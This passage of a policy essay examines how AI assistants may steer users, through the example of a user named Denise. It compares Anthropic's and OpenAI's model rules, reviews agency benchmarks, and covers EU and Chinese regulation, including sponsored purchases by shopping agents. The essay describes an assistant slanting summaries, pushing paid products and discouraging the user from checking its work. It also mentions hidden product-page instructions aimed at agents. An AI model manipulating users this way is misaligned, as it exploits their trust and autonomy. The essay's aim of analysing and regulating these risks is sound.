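Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The table compares the January 2026 constitution with the late 2025 revision of the Model Spec.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Claude should change minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses | The model must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or omission |
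| Reliance | Fine if the person would endorse it on reflection | The model should support people's ties to others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself |
| Engagement | Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | The model should not flatter users or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal |
| The user's choices | Claude may voice concerns but should respect decisions that are the person's to make | The model should help users on their own terms, and agents should stay within an agreed scope |

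OpenAI's rule on steering comes closer to covering the swimming pool summary, because four true sentences about cost are a clear case of selective emphasis. But the rule is about steering that serves the model's own agenda. If the slant is an accident of training and serves no agenda, it isn't clear that the model has broken the rule, even though Denise reads the same four sentences either way.

Anthropic suggests a warning sign that can apply even when the assistant has no agenda. Something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling the user how it is influencing her, or would expect her to be upset when she found out. Denise's assistant might be comfortable telling her that it drops anything she has missed twice. It might expect her to be upset, but only if it had some idea of what choir meant to her.

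Anthropic's example of reliance is a person who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. Claude should supply the code unless the person has said they want to improve. Denise's reliance on the assistant for groceries is much the same. Her Thursdays are harder to judge because, on reflection, she would now endorse staying at home, but the assistant has had two years to influence how she reflects.

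Anthropic also limits what other businesses can do with Claude. A company may restrict its Claude-based product to cooking questions, for example, but may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests. This limit would matter to Denise if a supermarket provided her assistant.

Both documents cover how a model behaves, but the company decides how often a briefing arrives and what counts as success in a product trial. Each company also wrote its own rules and can change them, so someone who shares Pettit's view of domination would say that Denise still depends on the company's good will. Neither document covers Muse, which runs on a Meta model.

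### Testing the promises

Sturgeon, Samuelson, Haimes and Anthis built HumanAgencyBench (2025) to test how well chatbots support people's control over their own lives. Language models wrote requests from imaginary users and graded the chatbots' replies. The benchmark covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not trying to change the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries.

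Support for users' agency was generally low to moderate and varied a lot between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at leaving people's values alone. This may be because a model trained to care about someone's welfare is more willing both to teach them and to argue with them about what they want. The test can't confirm this explanation, and it predates the 2026 constitution. The results do suggest that a single score for "supporting autonomy" would hide whether a model leaves people's values alone, which matters most for preference shaping.

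HumaneBench, released by Building Humane Technology in November 2025, also varied the system instructions given to chatbots. Models, including some that behaved well by default, were told to disregard the user's wellbeing, and most of those tested then became actively harmful. A model's good behavior under its usual instructions is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave if a provider changes them, and users don't normally see those instructions.

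Both benchmarks grade replies in a chat. An assistant could do well on either and still leave out choir, because nobody had asked about it.

### A ban with a high threshold

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if four conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect, and it must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

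The last condition excludes most of what has happened to Denise. If a sponsored sauce costs her a dollar more each week than the one she would have chosen, she loses $52 a year, which few people would call significant harm. Across a million users, the same loss totals $52 million. A regulator could argue that the total counts, because the article mentions harm to a group of persons and the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) mention harm that builds up over time. That would be a bold argument, since each member of the group would have lost only $52 in a year.

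A high threshold makes sense, because a law that banned every slanted suggestion under threat of a 7 per cent fine would also catch much ordinary advertising and some clumsy summaries. But the threshold leaves a wide range of less serious manipulation uncovered, and consumer law is the obvious way to cover it.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to do that for purchases in its *Digital Fairness Act*. The Commission writes in the explanatory memorandum that digital technology has brought "new and more sophisticated ways of influencing consumers' choices". The Act would carry over the substance of the existing 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add a chapter of new digital rules, which would apply directly in all 27 member states.

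The European Parliament and the governments of the member states still have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that there is no timetable. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act entered into force.

Article 26 deals with what the Commission calls automated systems, meaning software that can make legally binding decisions for its user, such as concluding a contract, without a person stepping in. According to the Czech trade magazine CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the law firm Bristows thinks the definition could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules, and it would still apply if the user approved every purchase.

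When someone first used such a system, the company offering it would have to make her choose which purchases the system must ask her to confirm. She could choose to confirm every contract, only some, based on criteria she sets (such as a maximum price), or none, and she could change her choice at any time. Before asking her to confirm a purchase, the system would have to show her the main facts about it, including the price and the seller. These rules would not cover financial services.

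Many people would probably be cautious at first. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66 per cent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 per cent trusted it to place an order. Those answers may change after a few months of correct grocery deliveries. It is harder to know what happens to users who have stopped confirming the assistant's actions.

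In Article 26(4)(b), the Commission addresses cases where the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must then disclose the payment or conflict and get the user's confirmation, even if she has told it never to ask. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, points out that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within its instructions, while one funded by commissions or sponsored placements would have to ask the user each time.

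### The sponsored sauce

Suppose Denise lived in Ireland, the Act were in force as proposed, and she had told her assistant to order up to €100 of groceries a week without asking her. One week, the basket holds 30 items, including a jar of sauce whose maker paid the provider to include it. The sauce maker isn't a party to her contract with the supermarket. But the recitals give sponsored suggestions as an example, so the payment would probably trigger the rule.

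The rule applies to each contract, and a grocery order is plausibly one contract. So a single jar of sauce whose maker paid the provider could hold up the whole order until Denise responds. That gives the provider a reason to turn down the sauce maker's money, because an assistant that interrupts her at work every week is a worse product. This incentive may be the rule's most useful effect, and it doesn't depend on Denise reading anything.

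If the provider takes the money anyway, the protection is weaker. Denise sees a message above a list of 30 items, most of which she wants, saying that one is sponsored, and she taps "confirm". In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the effect of an AI's promotion. A confirmation might work better because she has to stop and answer. But CIOtrends' list of what she must be told doesn't include which sauce the assistant would have picked if nobody had paid.

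Some of the wording is also unsettled. Bristows asks whether a commission that a shop pays only after a completed sale is a payment "for proposing" a contract. On a weekly €100 basket, a 3 per cent commission would earn the provider €156 a year. If such commissions don't count as payments or create a conflict of interest, providers could convert their sponsorship deals into commissions and the assistant would never have to stop and ask. A supermarket's own assistant raises the opposite problem, because the supermarket always has an interest in selling its products. William Fry observes that, read strictly, the rule would prevent such an assistant from ever buying from its own shop without asking.

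It is also unclear what counts as a "conflict of interest". A supermarket that pays nothing for placement in Muse may still spend heavily on Instagram ads. The final text, or a court, would have to settle whether that gives Meta a conflict when Muse picks a supermarket.

The proposal covers other parts of Denise's week unevenly. The table applies the proposal and the AI Act to four things her assistant might do.

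| What the assistant does | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Digital Fairness Act as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a sponsored sauce | Harm probably too small | Must disclose the payment and ask |
| Summarises only the costs of the swimming pool | Possible, but purpose and significant harm are hard to show | Probably nothing, since a vote isn't a purchase |
| Discourages her from reading the insurer's letter | Possible if she loses a lot of money | Possible, if it affects a purchase or keeps her subscribed |
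| Leaves out choir | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |

The third row depends on how the proposal defines a "transactional decision", because a commercial practice is unfair mainly when it distorts one. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) explains that continuing to use a service would explicitly count. A provider might therefore have to defend using warmth to stop Denise from checking its work if that kept her subscribed. Article 10, which prohibits online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, could also apply.

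Proving any of this would require evidence from inside the company. Article 34 would let courts and authorities order a trader to disclose how an online practice is designed and operates, subject to protection for trade secrets. This could matter more for Denise than the sponsorship rule, since most of the steering described so far leaves no trace a user could find. A regulator could ask for the tests a provider ran on different openings for its summaries.

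The proposal is less useful when an assistant simply makes a mistake. It leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so 27 legal systems would determine who pays if an agent misreads an instruction and orders thirty jars of sauce. It also doesn't settle what happens when a merchant manipulates the agent instead of the person, for example with instructions hidden on a product page.

### Switching off what keeps people hooked

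Article 17 covers products that are designed, or can reasonably be expected, to encourage compulsive or excessive use. Their makers would have to let users switch off the features responsible. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists autoplay, unrelated notifications, rewards or penalties for frequent use, and simulated relationships that encourage people to continue. The recitals link such relationships to AI companions and general chatbots. If Denise's assistant ended each evening by asking whether she wanted to talk about her day, she could turn that off and still use the calendar.

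This helps with emotional dependence and with habits people dislike, but it does little for someone who depends on an assistant because it works well. Denise has forgotten how to plan a week, although she doesn't use her assistant compulsively, and disabling a feature wouldn't bring the skill back. Other rules in the proposal would make subscriptions easier to end. They would require an online cancellation function and let people end indefinitely extended contracts with one month's notice. But a cancel button would save Denise perhaps ten minutes of the 40 hours that leaving takes in the invented figures.

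China has gone further on emotional dependence, with rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. It prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to make it easy to leave.

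A ban on designing for dependence applies to the target a company sets its engineers, which an off switch can't change. But the ban is difficult to enforce, because a company can aim for satisfaction or retention and produce dependence as a by-product. The two-hour reminder would miss people who use an assistant in short bursts. An assistant that orders food and books the dentist might also fall outside the rules unless it began asking users how they felt. The rules come from a state that heavily censors what chatbots may say, which shows that a government can limit a provider's influence over users while keeping plenty of its own.

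### Too little or too much

Researchers in consumer law and related fields have mostly welcomed the European proposal. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, regard it as an important adaptation to changing digital markets if authorities enforce it consistently. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, argued in 2025 that the Act must regulate purchasing agents explicitly, and the Commission's impact assessment cites his work. He considers the articles on agents the most innovative part of the proposal and says the disclosure duty should stop agents from becoming "double agents".

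Some critics think the protections are too narrow. Anna Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, points out that some of the restrictions would protect only minors. For example, traders could not target adverts using profiles of people they know to be minors, or using sensitive data such as health information. The Commission's preferred option included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits this ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If Denise's assistant worked out that she gives in to offers late on a Friday, the ban on profiling wouldn't stop it from using that, though the general rules on manipulation might.

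Before the proposal came out, the DSA Observatory (2026) had asked for a more ambitious rule, under which a company would breach its professional duty by exploiting "digital asymmetry". The term means the advantage a company has from knowing and controlling much more than its customer. The rule would fit an assistant that manages everything well, since the asymmetry is built into the product. But it would give companies very little idea of what they may do, because nearly everything an assistant does for Denise relies on knowing more than she does at that moment.

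Businesses already complain about vagueness. *The Digital Fairness Act*, by the British industry body techUK, calls the definition of dark patterns (designs that trick or manipulate people into a choice) "somewhat vague". The Commission has tried to answer this with a list of ten patterns that are always unfair, such as false claims that a product is about to sell out. An earlier objection was that the Act might duplicate existing law. *Digital Fairness Act*, by the law firm A&L Goodbody, observed that Europe's last round of consumer reforms was still settling in when the Commission began work on the next. The duplication objection has some force against the general ban on manipulation, which overlaps with older rules on misleading and aggressive practices. It has much less force against Article 26, because the 2005 directive has nothing comparable on agents that buy things.

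The most practical worry is that people will stop reading the confirmation requests. Ströbele Romero warns that one of the Act's rules could become the new cookie banner, and the same seems true of confirmations for sponsored purchases. If five of Denise's orders each week were sponsored, she would get 260 requests a year, and within a few months she would be dismissing them unread. The provider chooses how many sponsored deals to accept, so it also controls how tired of the requests she gets. Capping the number of requests, or letting her refuse all sponsored items, would protect her better than another message.

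Britain is relying on existing law for now. Its digital regulators said in late 2026 that consumer law already applies to AI products and that businesses remain responsible for what their agents do. They also asked companies to think about how to disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. This request has a similar aim to Article 26(4)(b) but doesn't include its duty to stop and ask.

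### Whose agent may enter the shop?

An assistant can only shop for Denise in shops that let it in. Amazon sued Perplexity over the shopping agent in its Comet browser and obtained a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, cancelled that order. According to William Fry's summary, the court reasoned that, on the record before it, the person who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems under the federal law against computer break-ins.

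The ruling treats the agent as an extension of the user, much as the European proposal does. This helps Denise, because a shop can't so easily turn her use of an assistant into a computer crime. But the ruling concerned one statute and a temporary order, and it didn't require Amazon to admit agents. Amazon blocked Muse that autumn.

The European proposal wouldn't oblige the shop to admit Denise's assistant either. It would protect her neighbour, who still does her own shopping, because Article 26 would stop merchants from forcing customers to use an automated system. Shops have some good reasons to refuse assistants, including fraud and the load that automated visitors put on a site. They also have a commercial reason, since they don't want agents comparing prices all day. If large shops can choose which assistants to admit, they gain influence over which providers survive. A provider that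 makes a deal for access may then have a conflict of interest it would need to disclose.

Treating the agent's act as the user's act gives Denise the right to send an assistant, but it may also make her pay for the assistant's mistakes.

### A duty of loyalty

William Fry describes Article 26(4)(b) as a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification". The duty of loyalty comes from older law on fiduciaries, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, who must put the interests of the people who depend on them ahead of their own. In 2016 the American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". He thought these companies should owe people duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because people have to trust the companies, can't see what they do and are easily harmed by them.

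Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the part about loyalty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Under their proposal, a company that people trust with their data may not process that data or design its tools in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Because the duty covers design as well as data, a provider that trained its assistant to discourage Denise from checking its work would be disloyal even if her data never left her phone.

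The European rule requires less than this. It permits the conflict if the provider discloses it and the user agrees, and it applies only when there is something to buy. A general duty would also cover the briefing and the summary. Unlike a blacklist of ten patterns, it would cover steering that nobody has listed in advance.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection to treating companies as fiduciaries of their users in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and cannot also be loyal to its users if the company earns its money by selling advertisers access to them. They feared that the fiduciary label would make such companies look trustworthy without changing how they earn their money. The objection is weaker against a company funded by subscriptions, though that company also benefits when users find it hard to leave. A court could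 probably recognise a hidden payment as disloyal, but it would find it much harder to decide how easy a loyal company must make it for users to leave.

A duty of loyalty also doesn't settle which of a person's wishes count, and neither do Carroll's eight standards. This difficulty would remain even if no provider had a conflict of interest. Loyalty works well when the person knows what she wants. A loyal lawyer asks whether her client wants to settle and then tries to get the best settlement. But an assistant loyal to Denise's present wishes will leave her Thursdays empty, while one loyal to the wishes she had when she signed up will keep suggesting choir even though she says she has gone off it.

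Richards and Hartzog's phrase "best interests" needn't mean whatever someone currently prefers, but then somebody has to decide what Denise's best interests are. If the provider decides, the duty of loyalty would permit paternalism. Human professionals handle this partly by asking: a financial adviser is supposed to check now and then whether a client's goals have changed, and the client comes to the meeting having talked to a spouse or a friend. An assistant could do something similar once a year by showing Denise what she said she wanted last January and asking whether she still wants it.

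A duty of loyalty would help her most where the provider gains from the change in her. If the provider earned more from ready meals than from vegetables, and she cooked less as a result, she could complain of disloyalty whatever she now prefers to eat. It is harder to see what she could claim about no longer going to choir, because nobody made money from her staying at home and a judge would have to decide that she ought to be singing to rule in her favour.
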